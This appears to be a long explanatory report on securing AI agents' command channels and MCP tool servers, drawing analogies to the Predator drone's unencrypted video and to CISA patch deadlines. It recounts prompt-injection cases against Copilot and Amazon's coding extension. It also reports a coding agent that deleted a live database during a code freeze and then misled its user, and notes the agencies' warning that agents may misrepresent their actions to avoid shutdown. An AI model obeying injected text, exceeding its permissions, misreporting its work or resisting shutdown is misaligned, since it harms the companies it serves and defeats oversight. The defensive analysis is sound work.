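Militants in Iraq had to receive a radio signal to watch the Predator's video, but someone on another continent can call an MCP server on the public internet. Censys found servers in 56 countries, and because they all use the same protocol, one program can contact any of them. According to Wiz, 80 percent of the cloud environments in its data contain MCP, and about one in six of those, or roughly 13 percent of all the environments, exposes at least one server.

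An open tool server can also do more damage than an open video downlink, because it may accept commands that change something. After access to sensitive data, the most common problem Wiz found was servers that offered anonymous callers tools to create, change or delete records. One of them handled a company's identity and access management, the system that controls who can use its applications.

Wiz did not try these tools, so some might not have worked. Censys classified 687 services, about 5 percent of its total, as offering control of the underlying system, and the same caution applies to them. Roughly 90 servers had tools whose names indicated that they could run commands, but Censys did not test whether they would do so for a stranger. These figures count what servers advertised, and the number that would have carried out a stranger's request is probably smaller.

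The closest equivalent to an unprotected control link is a server that places an AI agent behind an open tool. Wiz found some servers like this whose agents could run commands on the company's systems. An anonymous caller could give such an agent instructions in ordinary language, and only the model's own judgment could prevent it from carrying them out. Wiz also confirmed that a small number of exposed servers would return temporary credentials for their cloud accounts. In those cases, the missing protection affected both the orders an agent received and the information it returned.

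Harm of this kind can be hard to notice. An open server typically uses its own stored credentials to reach a database, so the database receives a valid request whether the caller is an employee or a stranger. Wiz notes that there is no failed login to raise an alarm. The lack of publicly reported thefts from open MCP servers is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred.

### Nobody can order a retrofit

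The Air Force owned its drones and could order their retrofit, but nobody has that authority over MCP servers. Soria Parra told Stack Overflow that engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft steer the protocol together, and that Anthropic has donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software projects. He described MCP as "just a specification on a website" that people must follow if they want their programs to work together.

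Different companies also maintain the software kits that developers use to build servers. For example, MCP's creators told Latent Space in April 2025 that Microsoft had full control of the kit for the C# programming language. A change to the specification reaches a server only after the relevant kit supports it and the server's operator installs the new version.

Under the policy they adopted in July 2026, the maintainers normally keep a feature in the specification for at least twelve months after marking it for removal, so that developers' software doesn't break without warning. A year is short compared with the time the Predator's retrofit took. But even after a feature is removed, people can keep running old servers for as long as old clients can connect to them.

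Companies that make popular agents have more immediate influence. Anthropic lists more than 950 MCP servers in its directory for Claude and could reject any that lack authentication. That would give a company selling a product to Claude's users a strong reason to protect its server. It would not protect an internal database that an employee had put on the internet by mistake, because nobody would have submitted it to the directory.

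Decentralization makes the repair easier in one way. Unlike the Air Force, the operator of an internal MCP server can add a check on callers or disconnect the server from the internet without coordinating the change across thousands of other devices. But the operator has to know that the server is open, and the company with the customer database learned from researchers that its server was open.

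## What would secure an AI agent's command channel?

Suppose an engineer at an online shop asks an AI agent to fix a fault in the checkout page and release the fix to the live site. The agent plans the work, calls tools that edit and release software, and reports the result. Each step can go wrong, and protecting one does little to protect the others. Most of the protections below come from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

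### The engineer gives the order

A login keeps strangers from giving orders in an engineer's name, but it doesn't determine what she may order. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad access to its files so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a patch and delete the firewall's logs, and it does both. The agent had permission to delete the logs, but nobody had set up a check on whether the insider did. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. To prevent it, the company has to check the permissions of the person asking as well as the agent's.

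The agencies also recommend cryptographic signatures on commands, so that a tool can detect any change to a command after the engineer sent it. For connections between agents and services, they recommend mutual TLS, in which the programs at both ends of an encrypted link prove their identities. They overstate its protection when they write that it ensures non-repudiation, meaning that a sender cannot later deny having sent a message, because both ends of the link share the keys that protect its messages. A signature made with the sender's own key is much better evidence of who sent a message.

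Even a signed order can do harm if someone records it and sends it again. A replayed order from last month could restore an old version of the checkout page to the live site, along with faults that engineers have since fixed. The agencies recommend freshness checks to prevent this. For example, each order could carry an expiry time and a number that the tool accepts only once.

### The agent passes it on

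If the agent calls its tools with the engineer's own access token, the tools' logs attribute every action to her. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes a case in which hostile text leads an agent to export a customer list at 2 a.m., and an investigator would find a legitimate employee running a legitimate export. OAuth token exchange, a standard that has been stable since January 2020, could remedy this by identifying both the person who delegated the task and the agent acting for them in one token. A tool could then let the engineer do something herself that it blocks her agent from doing.

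Delegation gets harder when the agent hands part of the job to a second agent, which may call a third. The agencies recommend that every delegation have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. But Darinor writes that nobody yet enforces the chain, and WorkOS reports that NIST treats delegation through several agents as an open question. Until that question is answered, a company that needs to know who ordered a release should keep its delegation chains short.

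The agencies also want each agent to have its own keys and an entry in a registry of approved agents. The company can then cut off one compromised agent without disturbing the rest, the way a pay television company blocks a single stolen box.

### The tool acts

A stolen credential does less damage if it works only briefly and for one purpose. The agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is complete, and issuing the most powerful ones only when an agent needs them. The shop's agent might have permission to read code all day but to release only the checkout page, and only for ten minutes.

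The tool should check that permission on every request. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions that it stored at startup. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component uses those stale decisions to reach account functions, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

A faulty release could stop the shop from taking orders, so a person should approve each release. The agencies want designers or operators to decide which actions need approval, because an agent deciding for itself could treat a risky action as routine. The approval should also apply to one exact version of the code. Otherwise, the agent could edit the code after the engineer approves its summary, and the release would include changes she never approved.

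### The result comes back

An agent's own report is not reliable evidence of what it did. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* recounts a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software, and then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. The agent evidently still had access to delete the database, so the freeze was only an instruction.

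The agencies therefore recommend keeping agents in an environment where they cannot write to the logs and having independent monitoring systems compare an agent's reports with the system's own records. A person should review any request to delete logs.

An engineer who sees a release going wrong also needs a way to stop it. The stop command needs authentication and authorization like any other order, because otherwise an outsider could halt the company's work. But a company can reasonably let more people stop an agent than start one, because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a bad release.

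Stopping an agent shouldn't depend on its cooperation, since the agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid a shutdown. Ending the agent's program from outside and canceling its credentials is safer. Even then, a tool that checks tokens without consulting their issuer may accept a canceled token until it expires. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) also includes verifying and strengthening containment before letting the agent resume, a step that a hurried team could skip.

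### How OAuth 2.1 works in MCP

In MCP, the agent can get its credentials through OAuth 2.1. If the shop's release tool is an MCP server that uses it, Model Context Protocol sets out roughly these steps:

1. The agent's software contacts the release server without a token. The server refuses the request and replies with directions for finding its authorization server, usually along with the permissions the request needs.
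2. The software looks up the authorization server and identifies itself, for example with a web address where its maker has published a description of it.
3. The software invents a random secret and opens the engineer's browser at the authorization server. It sends a scrambled version of the secret, the address of the release server and the permissions it wants.
4. The engineer approves the request. The authorization server sends a temporary code back through her browser.
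5. The software exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token. Someone who had intercepted the code could not do this without the secret.
6. The software attaches the token to every request, and the release server checks it each time.
7. If the agent later tries something the token does not cover, the server names the missing permission. The software can then ask for a new token.

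Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires developers who adopt the scheme to use the random secret, encrypt connections to the authorization server and check that a token is meant for that MCP server. It only recommends short-lived tokens, so an authorization server could issue a token that lasts a year and still comply with MCP.

Developers also have to decide what each permission allows. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists trusting the permissions in a token without further checks by the server as a common mistake. A permission called "release" does not specify which application the engineer may release, or whether she may do it during a code freeze.

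Tokens can easily grant too much access. The agent's client software should request only the permissions it needs, but if the server doesn't specify any, the client requests everything on the server's published list. MCP's maintainers defend this because a general-purpose client cannot determine which permissions it needs, and they intend the list to be minimal. Yet they also list publishing every possible permission as a common mistake. A careless developer can therefore issue powerful tokens without breaking a mandatory rule.

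Permissions also accumulate, because when the software asks for a new permission, it should request its earlier ones again to avoid losing them. An agent that first reads code and later releases it will hold both permissions until the token expires. This saves the engineer from repeated prompts but conflicts with the agencies' advice to withdraw elevated rights as soon as a subtask ends. A developer could avoid the conflict by getting a separate, short-lived token for the release.

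An access token works for whoever holds it and does not serve as a signature on the order it accompanies. Developers who use OAuth therefore still have to build signed orders, approval of individual actions and the stop command themselves. Servers also use reference numbers to keep track of long jobs, and an attacker might guess or steal one. For this reason, MCP forbids servers that use authorization from treating possession of such a number as proof of identity.

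The main protection for tool servers on the user's own computer is consent. Software that installs such a server with one click must show the user the exact command it will run and get their approval. Running the server in a restricted environment would limit the damage from a malicious one, but this is only recommended.

WorkOS (2026) reports that developers still widely omit two mandatory steps: naming the intended server when requesting a token, and having the server check that the token was meant for it. WorkOS sells login software, so it has an interest in finding such mistakes.

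### Why a secure channel can still deliver hostile text

All of these protections can work as intended and still leave the agent open to prompt injection. Suppose the engineer tells the agent to read customers' complaints before it fixes the checkout page, and a stranger has put instructions for the agent in one of the complaints. The complaint arrives unaltered over an authenticated connection from the company's own ticket system, but that doesn't mean the company wants the agent to obey it.

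Ordinary software handles this more easily because its developers can separate commands from data. A ticket system stores a complaint as text, even if the complaint contains instructions. A language model receives the engineer's order and the complaint as text in the same context, and must infer from that text which parts are orders.

Cycode describes two kinds of attack from 2025. In one, a crafted email extracted corporate data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking on anything. In the other, an attacker used a proposed code change to insert data-wiping instructions into Amazon's AI coding extension, which delivered them to nearly a million developers. Authenticating the sender would not have helped those developers, because the extension did come from Amazon.

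Some defenses are meant to make the agent recognize hostile text. Developers can give the model a hierarchy in which the operator's instructions outrank anything it reads in a document. They can also filter incoming text and check what tools return. These measures are worth having, but the model can still misjudge hostile text, and filters can miss it. The agencies claim only that strong controls on inputs "can partially mitigate" many common risks.

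A filter that catches nearly all hostile texts can still fail against a persistent attacker. Suppose it catches 99 percent of them and each attempt is independent. An attacker who submits 100 hostile complaints then has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. A real attacker might do better by learning from the failures. The model may still ignore a text that gets through, but the company shouldn't let a costly action depend on its doing so.

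Other defenses limit the damage if an agent follows hostile text. The agencies suggest dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as reading, coordinating and acting. At the shop, the agent that reads complaints would have no permission to change or release code. It could pass only a few fixed details, such as the affected page and an error number, to the agent that edits the software, because free text might carry the hostile instructions with it. But the second agent would then lack details that might have helped it find the fault.

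The agencies also recommend having another agent check new tasks against company policy before they run. This could catch an order unrelated to checkout, such as one to delete customer records. But if the checking agent reads the same hostile complaint, it may make the same mistake. Limits enforced by software outside the model are more dependable, since an agent without permission to release code cannot release it, whatever it has read.

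For any action that could do serious damage, a company should therefore rely mainly on narrow permissions and human approval, and treat filters as an extra. The agencies are stricter and advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which rules out releasing live software. But they also recommend controls for high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

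### When the agent loses contact

An agent that can no longer reach its operator has to do whatever its developers chose in advance, like a drone whose control link fails. Suppose the shop's agent is updating 20 servers one after another and loses contact halfway through the ninth.

| Response | Time the agent acts out of contact | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | None | The ninth server is half updated and may fail |
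| Finish the current step, then stop | 1.5 minutes | The current step may be the harmful one |
| Continue to the end | 34.5 minutes | Nobody can keep a faulty release from reaching the other servers |

Stopping, whether immediately or after the ninth server, leaves the shop running two versions of its software. It also lets an attacker halt the company's work just by blocking the channel. Continuing is worse, because an attacker who blocks the channel can then keep the engineer from stopping an agent that is already doing damage.

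The agencies recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the problem to a person. But an agent that has lost contact may be unable to reach anyone, so the company needs another way to alert a person, such as an alarm that the release system raises when the agent stops communicating. The agencies also recommend designing agents to keep some functions running when others fail. The shop's agent could stop releasing software but keep monitoring the site for errors.

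For most software work, the best choice is to finish the current step and then stop, as long as developers have made each step short and easy to reverse. Stopping immediately is better if the step could do serious, irreversible harm. Continuing makes sense mainly when stopping is dangerous, for instance when an agent is halfway through restoring a service that people urgently need.

An expired credential removes most of this choice because the tools reject further requests. An MCP server returns the same error code for expired and invalid tokens, so the agent may be unable to tell whether its token expired or someone withdrew its access. It should assume its access was withdrawn and stop. To avoid stopping partway through its work on a server, the agent can check the time left on its credential before each step. If each server takes three minutes, a ten-minute credential covers three servers,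 and the agent would have to renew it before starting a fourth.

The security of an agent's command channel depends heavily on how the agent renews its access. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that agents may keep working long after a user's first interaction, and that the July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describes how their software can request refresh tokens. These let the software obtain new access tokens without asking the user again, though the authorization server may decline to issue them.

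Refresh tokens suit long jobs, but using them comes close to deciding in advance that the agent will continue. The engineer may go home or leave the company while the agent keeps renewing its access until someone revokes it. The shop could allow automatic renewal for reading code but require a person's approval each time the agent needs permission to release it.

### What these protections cost

Approvals are the most visible burden. To use invented numbers, if the engineer's agent makes 200 tool calls a day and she spends ten seconds approving each one, she loses 33 minutes and probably stops reading the requests. If she approves only three releases and spends five minutes on each, she loses 15 minutes and has time to look at the code. Captain Compliance's *NIST’s Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on NIST's work, calls a system that asks about every tool call a "pop-up farm" and argues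 for saving human approval for rare, high-impact steps.

Approvals also cause delay. An agent that finishes a fix at 2 a.m. may have to wait until morning for someone to approve the release, which gives up part of the benefit of an agent that works at night. If a fault is costing the shop sales, the company might pay someone to be on call.

Permission prompts have a similar problem. MCP's maintainers warn that users decline requests that list too many permissions, but asking for permissions one at a time interrupts them more often. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (rohitraj.tech, 2026) describes a June 2026 MCP extension that reduces prompts by letting a company's login system grant access to every approved server when an employee logs in. Whoever approves the servers then makes the decision instead of the employee, so a mistaken approval affects everyone.

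The company also has to issue each agent's keys, keep the registry current and replace keys that leak. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage from a leak, but agents then depend on the service that issues the credentials. Checking every request with a central service, as the agencies advise, creates the same dependence. If that service works 99.9 percent of the time, agents will be unable to act for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

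Tighter rules can also break working software. A server that passes its callers' tokens on to other services needs new code to comply with MCP. If a company has given an agent one token with broad permissions, revoking that token disrupts everything the agent does. But authorization can improve without breaking software widely. Descope, a company that sells login software, classifies the removal of sessions from MCP in July 2026 as a breaking change, but not the six authorization improvements in the same version.

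The agencies warn that logs can become very large and hard to search, because agents produce long chains of reasoning and repeat large amounts of text. Logs also contain information about people. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people on whose behalf they act. A record that connects every action to the person who delegated it helps an investigator, but it also lets an employer follow that person's work in detail.

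### Who has to follow the guidance?

Most of the guidance on securing agents is voluntary. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with Australia and other countries on 1 May. It consists of recommendations and carries a disclaimer that the material is general in nature. After an August incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also advised individuals to limit agents to low-risk tasks and to keep a person reviewing their actions.

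NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, it published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper for a project on the subject. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST plans to demonstrate protections with commercially available technology and turn the results into a practical guide. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). This shows strong interest, but not that the respondents have protected their own agents.

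In a later blog post based on those comments, NIST described many of the problems as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". This suggests that much of the weakness in agents' channels is a known gap. Delegation through long chains of agents is a partial exception, because its standards are incomplete. Flanagan reports that at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, several groups were still discussing how to identify agents and trace what people had delegated to them.

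The October practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA are also voluntary. The agencies wrote them mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision, but say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker directed. An agent that obeys hostile text in a document would therefore seem to fall outside the definition, even if it did the same damage. A company that used this definition to decide which incidents to investigate could miss prompt injection.

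Industry groups cannot force anyone to follow their guidance. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, drew on more than 100 experts for its list of the ten most critical risks for agents, released on 9 December 2025. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) the following March. A customer could make either document binding by writing it into a contract.

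The Australian government comes closer to a binding rule, at least for its own agencies. Its *Agentic AI addendum introduction* contains requirements that agencies "must follow" to keep AI transparent, safe and ethical, but it states only that AI agents "should" operate with people who observe them and intervene when needed.

Much less evidence exists about how many organizations have adopted these protections. The best figure comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that about 41 percent of live remote MCP servers lacked authentication. The majority therefore have some check on callers, but the figure doesn't show how many limit a credential to one task, sign their orders or have a working stop command. In March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, described the identity systems that agents depend on as "still maturing" in their use and deployment. Darinor,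 a security writer, claims from impression rather than a count that most agent systems still impersonate their users.

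## What keeps a postponed fix from becoming permanent?

A company that puts off securing an AI agent usually has no deadline, because most of the guidance is voluntary. The Pentagon's exemption for small drones has no end date either. The simplest remedy is for the official who approves a system without some protection to also set a date when the approval expires, so that keeping the system in use after that requires a new decision.

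Other remedies keep people from forgetting the gap until it is fixed. One named person can be responsible for the risk, and the approval can list events that force an early review. Buyers can make the fix a condition of purchase. Manufacturers can switch protections on by default and eventually refuse connections from old, insecure versions. Someone can also publish how much of the work remains.

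There is little direct evidence of how well any of this works for drones or agents. The closest evidence comes from two civilian efforts: a US order that gave federal agencies deadlines for fixing software flaws, and the web's move to encrypted connections.

### Deadlines for federal agencies

In November 2021 CISA issued *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that set up a public catalog of flaws attackers were already using and ordered civilian agencies to fix them. Agencies normally had two weeks to fix each flaw, or six months if its official identifier dated from before 2021. If they couldn't, they had to take the equipment off the network or isolate it. They also had to assign responsibility for each action and report their progress.

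CISA told agencies that it "does not issue waivers or exceptions", but it also invited agencies having difficulty to discuss other protections and an estimated repair date, which seems similar to offering an extension. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports that the order carried no penalty for missing a deadline.

The best measurements of how long fixes take come from Bitsight, which scans the internet for vulnerable systems. In *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, Edwards (2024) analyzed Bitsight's 2023 data on more than a million organizations. The organizations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities and 621 days to fix other flaws.

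This difference is weak evidence that the deadlines worked, because most of the organizations did not have to obey them. The listed flaws were also more serious, with nearly 60 percent having the highest severity rating, compared with 30 percent of the others. Among flaws with that rating, organizations still fixed the listed ones 2.6 times as fast, but among medium-severity flaws the speeds were almost the same. The catalog may have helped simply by showing everyone which flaws attackers were using.

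A better test compares how federal agencies and other organizations handled the same listed flaws. Agencies fixed a 63 percent larger share of them by the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met that deadline 53.6 percent of the time and other organizations 34.2 percent.

The order therefore probably sped up repairs, but agencies still missed nearly half of those one-week deadlines. Some of their advantage may come from size, since Edwards found that large organizations fix flaws faster, and many federal agencies are large. The data cover only about a fifth of the catalog and only systems visible from the internet.

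The evidence for naming one responsible person is weaker. Experts whom Edwards consulted blamed slow repairs partly on divided responsibility, because security teams find the flaws but depend on IT teams to fix them. This diagnosis is sensible, but nobody compared agencies with one responsible person to agencies without one.

A more recent Verizon study of more than 13,000 organizations, reported by CyberScoop, found that they fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier. The median repair time rose from 32 to 43 days. Verizon and Bitsight studied different organizations and counted repairs differently, so their medians are not comparable. Verizon also found that organizations had more listed flaws to fix, which makes each deadline harder to meet.

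### The 2026 order

On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced a successor to the order, *BOD 26-04* (2026). Under the new directive, the urgency of a repair depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether the attacker gains partial or total control.

Satter (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, that agencies have three calendar days to fix the system, disable it or take it off the internet for the worst combinations. They have two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months for some of the less serious ones.

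Agencies must also reconsider a deadline when the facts change. For example, taking a system off the internet can change the time allowed, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. An agency therefore can't keep relying on an old judgment after connecting the system to new users.

Some flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade or rebuild. Waiting saves effort on minor problems, but the upgrade can slip and delay the fix, as happened when the Reaper's encryption was tied to a software release that ran late. Setting a latest calendar date for the fix would keep it from slipping with the upgrade.

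CISA also directed agencies to review their contracts, because the order binds a contractor only if its contract requires compliance. FedRAMP (2026), the program that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026. Making compliance a condition of federal purchases could bind many companies that CISA has no authority over, but this approach is too new to have produced results.

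Neither order would have done much about the Predator, because both exclude national security systems and some other military systems. CISA also lists a flaw only after it has reliable evidence of an attack and a clear remedy. The first captured laptop provided firm evidence in December 2008. By then, the military had thousands of receivers to replace and no finished fix.

A similar rule would also miss most open MCP servers, because a catalog can list a server only after someone finds and reports it, as researchers did with the open customer database. When officials or developers already know about a gap, the deadline should therefore run from the day the system enters service rather than the day someone proves an attack.

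### How the web became encrypted

Browsers use HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, to protect traffic and check that they have reached the right site. To support HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to its encryption key. Let's Encrypt, which opened to the public in December 2015, issues free certificates and automates their installation and renewal.

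Let's Encrypt (2017) and Increment published figures on HTTPS adoption in the Firefox browser, and SecurityWeek later reported worldwide figures from Let's Encrypt. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) described the trend in Google's Chrome.

| Date | Share of page loads using HTTPS | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2013 | About 30% | Firefox |
| December 2015 | Under 40% | Firefox |
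| June 2017 | About 58% | Worldwide figure from Let's Encrypt |
| Mid-2018 | 75% | Firefox |
| Early 2020 | 81% | Worldwide figure from Let's Encrypt |
| Around 2020 | 95–99% | Chrome |

The last two rows differ because they come from different browsers and users, so they do not show a sudden jump in 2020.

Free certificates probably had a large effect on HTTPS adoption, which grew by less than 5 percentage points a year in the two years before Let's Encrypt opened and by more than 12 points a year in the following year and a half. Let's Encrypt also reached sites that were unlikely to pay for certificates. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen and Moura, 2016) found that the service was succeeding at the cheaper end of the hosting market in its first year.

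But the 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance had already set off what Aertsen and Moura call an "encryption rush". Someone also has to finish installing a fix, even when it is free, and *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016) found that only 54 percent of domains with one of the free certificates were using it.

The effect of browser warnings is harder to assess. Browsers used to mark secure sites with a lock and leave insecure ones unmarked. According to Increment, they began reversing this in 2018. HTTPS use was rising quickly around then, but free certificates were also spreading, and the adoption figures can't separate their effect from that of the warnings. Sophos, a security company, credits both.

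After about 2020, the shift to encrypted traffic in Chrome nearly stopped, although free certificates, warnings and Google's published figures all remained. Google asked the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic why they had not switched. According to Thompson and colleagues, for many the change "simply has not received attention", though it was not especially hard. Many of their unencrypted addresses only redirected visitors to encrypted ones, so visitors never had time to see a warning.

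DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, announced on 21 October that Chrome now by default asks all users for permission before it makes an insecure connection to a public site. The old "Not Secure" label was easy to overlook and appeared only after the connection had exposed the user's data.

Google gave website owners a year's notice and tested the change on a small share of users. The median user in the test saw fewer than one warning a week, so the warnings are tolerable, but the test has not yet shown that they will lead the remaining sites to switch.

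Public measurement showed where the move to HTTPS had stalled, though it did not complete the move. The largest remaining source of unencrypted traffic was private sites, such as home routers and company intranets, which have trouble getting certificates because many networks reuse the same addresses. Chrome's new default exempts these sites, and Google has published HTTPS use with and without them. On Linux computers, it is 84 percent with private sites and nearly 97 percent without them. Anyone can therefore check whether the exempt group is growing, which is impossible with the Pentagon's exemption for small drones.

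### What carries over to agents and drones

Nobody owns all the websites, but a few browser makers can influence most of them. The makers of popular agents could influence MCP servers in a similar way, by warning users before an agent connects to a server that does not authenticate its callers, and later refusing the connection. At the company with the open customer database, such a warning might have alerted an employee to the mistake.

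But HTTPS normally proves a site's identity to its visitors, while an open MCP server doesn't check the identity of its callers. An attacker's software would ignore a warning, so the software kits for building servers are a better place for a secure default. A kit could require authentication on any server reachable over a network unless the developer turned it off. Public weather and news servers could still opt out, but nobody would leave a customer database open by forgetting a step.

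The web's move to encryption is a weaker comparison for drones. Let's Encrypt automated certificates for sites that could contact it over the internet, but some ROVER receivers were not allowed to transmit, and others belonged to allies whom nobody had listed. The order of the web's changes is more useful, since browser makers first made encryption cheap and added their strongest warnings once nearly all traffic was encrypted. An air force would likewise have to supply new receivers before it refused unencrypted video.

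### A sample exception record

Suppose a hospital wants its agents to look up medical supplies during a flu outbreak, but the login software for the tool server is six weeks late. The hospital could approve the server with a one-page record.

| Entry | Signed 1 February 2027 | Revised 19 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | The server answers any program on the supply network without checking who is calling | Same gap, but a supplier's network can now reach the server too |
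| Reason | Wards need quick stock counts during the outbreak; login software is due on 15 March | The outbreak has ended; the server now only saves staff some phone calls |
| Who could be harmed | The hospital, if an intruder reads its stock levels | Patients, if a false order leaves a ward without medicine |
| Temporary limits | Read-only tools; no patient records; daily log check | Supplier link closed and new ordering tool removed today |
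| Owner | Hannah Boyle, head of supply systems | Hannah Boyle; the chief nurse must approve any extension |
| Expiry | 15 March; the server shuts down unless it authenticates callers | 26 February, with the same automatic shutdown |
| Earlier review | New network link, tool that can change records, unknown caller, end of the outbreak, or reported attack on similar servers | Any new link or tool, unknown caller, or reported attack |

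Postponing the fix is reasonable at first, because the wards have an urgent need and an intruder could learn little and change nothing. Then an engineer connects a supplier and adds a tool that places orders. Nobody has attacked the server, but the risk Boyle accepted on record is no longer the current risk, and his reason for accepting it no longer holds.

She closes the link and removes the tool at once, then gives the wards a week to go back to phoning the storeroom. Because the exception has an expiry date, the server will shut down if she forgets about it, rather than keep running.

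The entry on who could be harmed also affects who has to agree. At first the risk was mainly to the hospital's business, and Boyle could judge that risk. Once patients could be harmed, someone responsible for their care needed a say.

### Extensions, workarounds and emergencies

Exceptions with expiry dates can end up being extended routinely. An official with 40 to renew may sign them all without reading them, and the paperwork then makes neglect look like a decision. CISA's rule has no formal waivers, yet The Register notes that, by CISA's own admission, agencies sometimes miss the deadlines.

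The hospital could require a more senior person to approve each extension and make the owner provide new evidence that the original assumptions still hold. It could also publish the number of extensions internally. These are sensible precautions, but neither the federal deadlines nor the web's transition tested them.

An automatic shutdown is stronger, but it suits only systems people can manage without. Hospital staff can phone a storeroom, but soldiers under fire may have no substitute for a drone's video, so an expired exception should not cut it off. Expiry could instead stop the military from buying more unprotected aircraft and receivers, which would limit the cost of the eventual retrofit without disrupting current operations.

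Strict rules can also push people toward worse methods. Browsers block encrypted pages from sending unencrypted requests, which normally protects users. But some manufacturers offer web pages that set up devices on a customer's home network, and those devices usually lack certificates. Thompson and colleagues explain that these pages had to stay unencrypted to avoid the block. The rule was meant to encourage encryption, but it kept manufacturers from encrypting their setup pages. Google later let encrypted pages reach local devices if the user agrees, which gave manufacturers a safer way to set them up.

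Something similar could happen with agents. An employee who has to wait months for an approved server may set up an unofficial one without security staff knowing. It's unclear how often this happens, but the risk is a good reason to offer quick, limited approval for low-risk uses alongside the strict rules.

The best argument for fielding a system early is that waiting does harm too, as it could have with ROVER. An expiring exception avoids that harm at the start because it allows immediate use. The decision is harder when an emergency lasts for years. Officials may then be right to renew the exception several times, but they should base each renewal on the current threat, not on the absence of visible trouble since the last one.

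### How AI shortens a safe exception

Attackers exploited flaws quickly even before they had capable AI. According to CISA's guidance on the 2021 order, they used 42 percent of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, 50 percent within two days and 75 percent within 28 days. A two-week deadline was therefore already too slow to prevent the first attacks on many of these flaws, though it could still prevent later ones.

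CISA cited AI as one reason for the shorter limits in 2026. Its acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, told reporters that defenders could not take weeks to patch systems "that can be autonomously exploited en masse". The written order says only that AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

There is good evidence that AI models have become better at exploiting software flaws. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found a real jump in this ability, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less certain.

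The evidence that AI has already sped up attacks on fielded systems is weaker. The slower repairs in Verizon's study don't show this, because, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* points out, the study's data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws.

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, show how little time defenders may now get. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that researchers had found them in audits using OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. By 27 October, attackers were exploiting the flaws and CISA had given federal agencies until 29 October to address them, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded. In this case AI helped defenders find the flaws first,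 but everyone running PHP then had to act within days.

An MCP server without authentication is in a worse position because an attacker can use it without exploiting a flaw. AI could still make the server more dangerous by finding it sooner and working out what its tools can do. Nobody has measured how much difference this makes.

If the daily risk of abuse is small and AI makes it five times as high, a security exception can last only about one fifth as long for the same total risk. Suppose an open server has a 0.1 percent chance of being abused on any given day. Over a 90-day exception, the chance of abuse is 8.6 percent. If AI raises the daily chance to 0.5 percent, the chance over 90 days becomes 36 percent, and the exception would have to end after 18 days to keep the risk at its original level.

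The acceptable delay also depends on the damage an intruder could do. By CISA's reasoning, a flaw in a server that is open to the internet and can run commands belongs with those that agencies must deal with in three days. The operator can usually meet that deadline by disconnecting the server. A fix for an internal server that only reads harmless data could reasonably wait a few weeks, provided that the exception ends early if the server gains a new connection or tool.

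A drone fleet that takes years to refit cannot meet a limit of days or weeks. Officials can still review the fleet's exception every few days or weeks and restrict what it covers, for example to video for troops already in combat.
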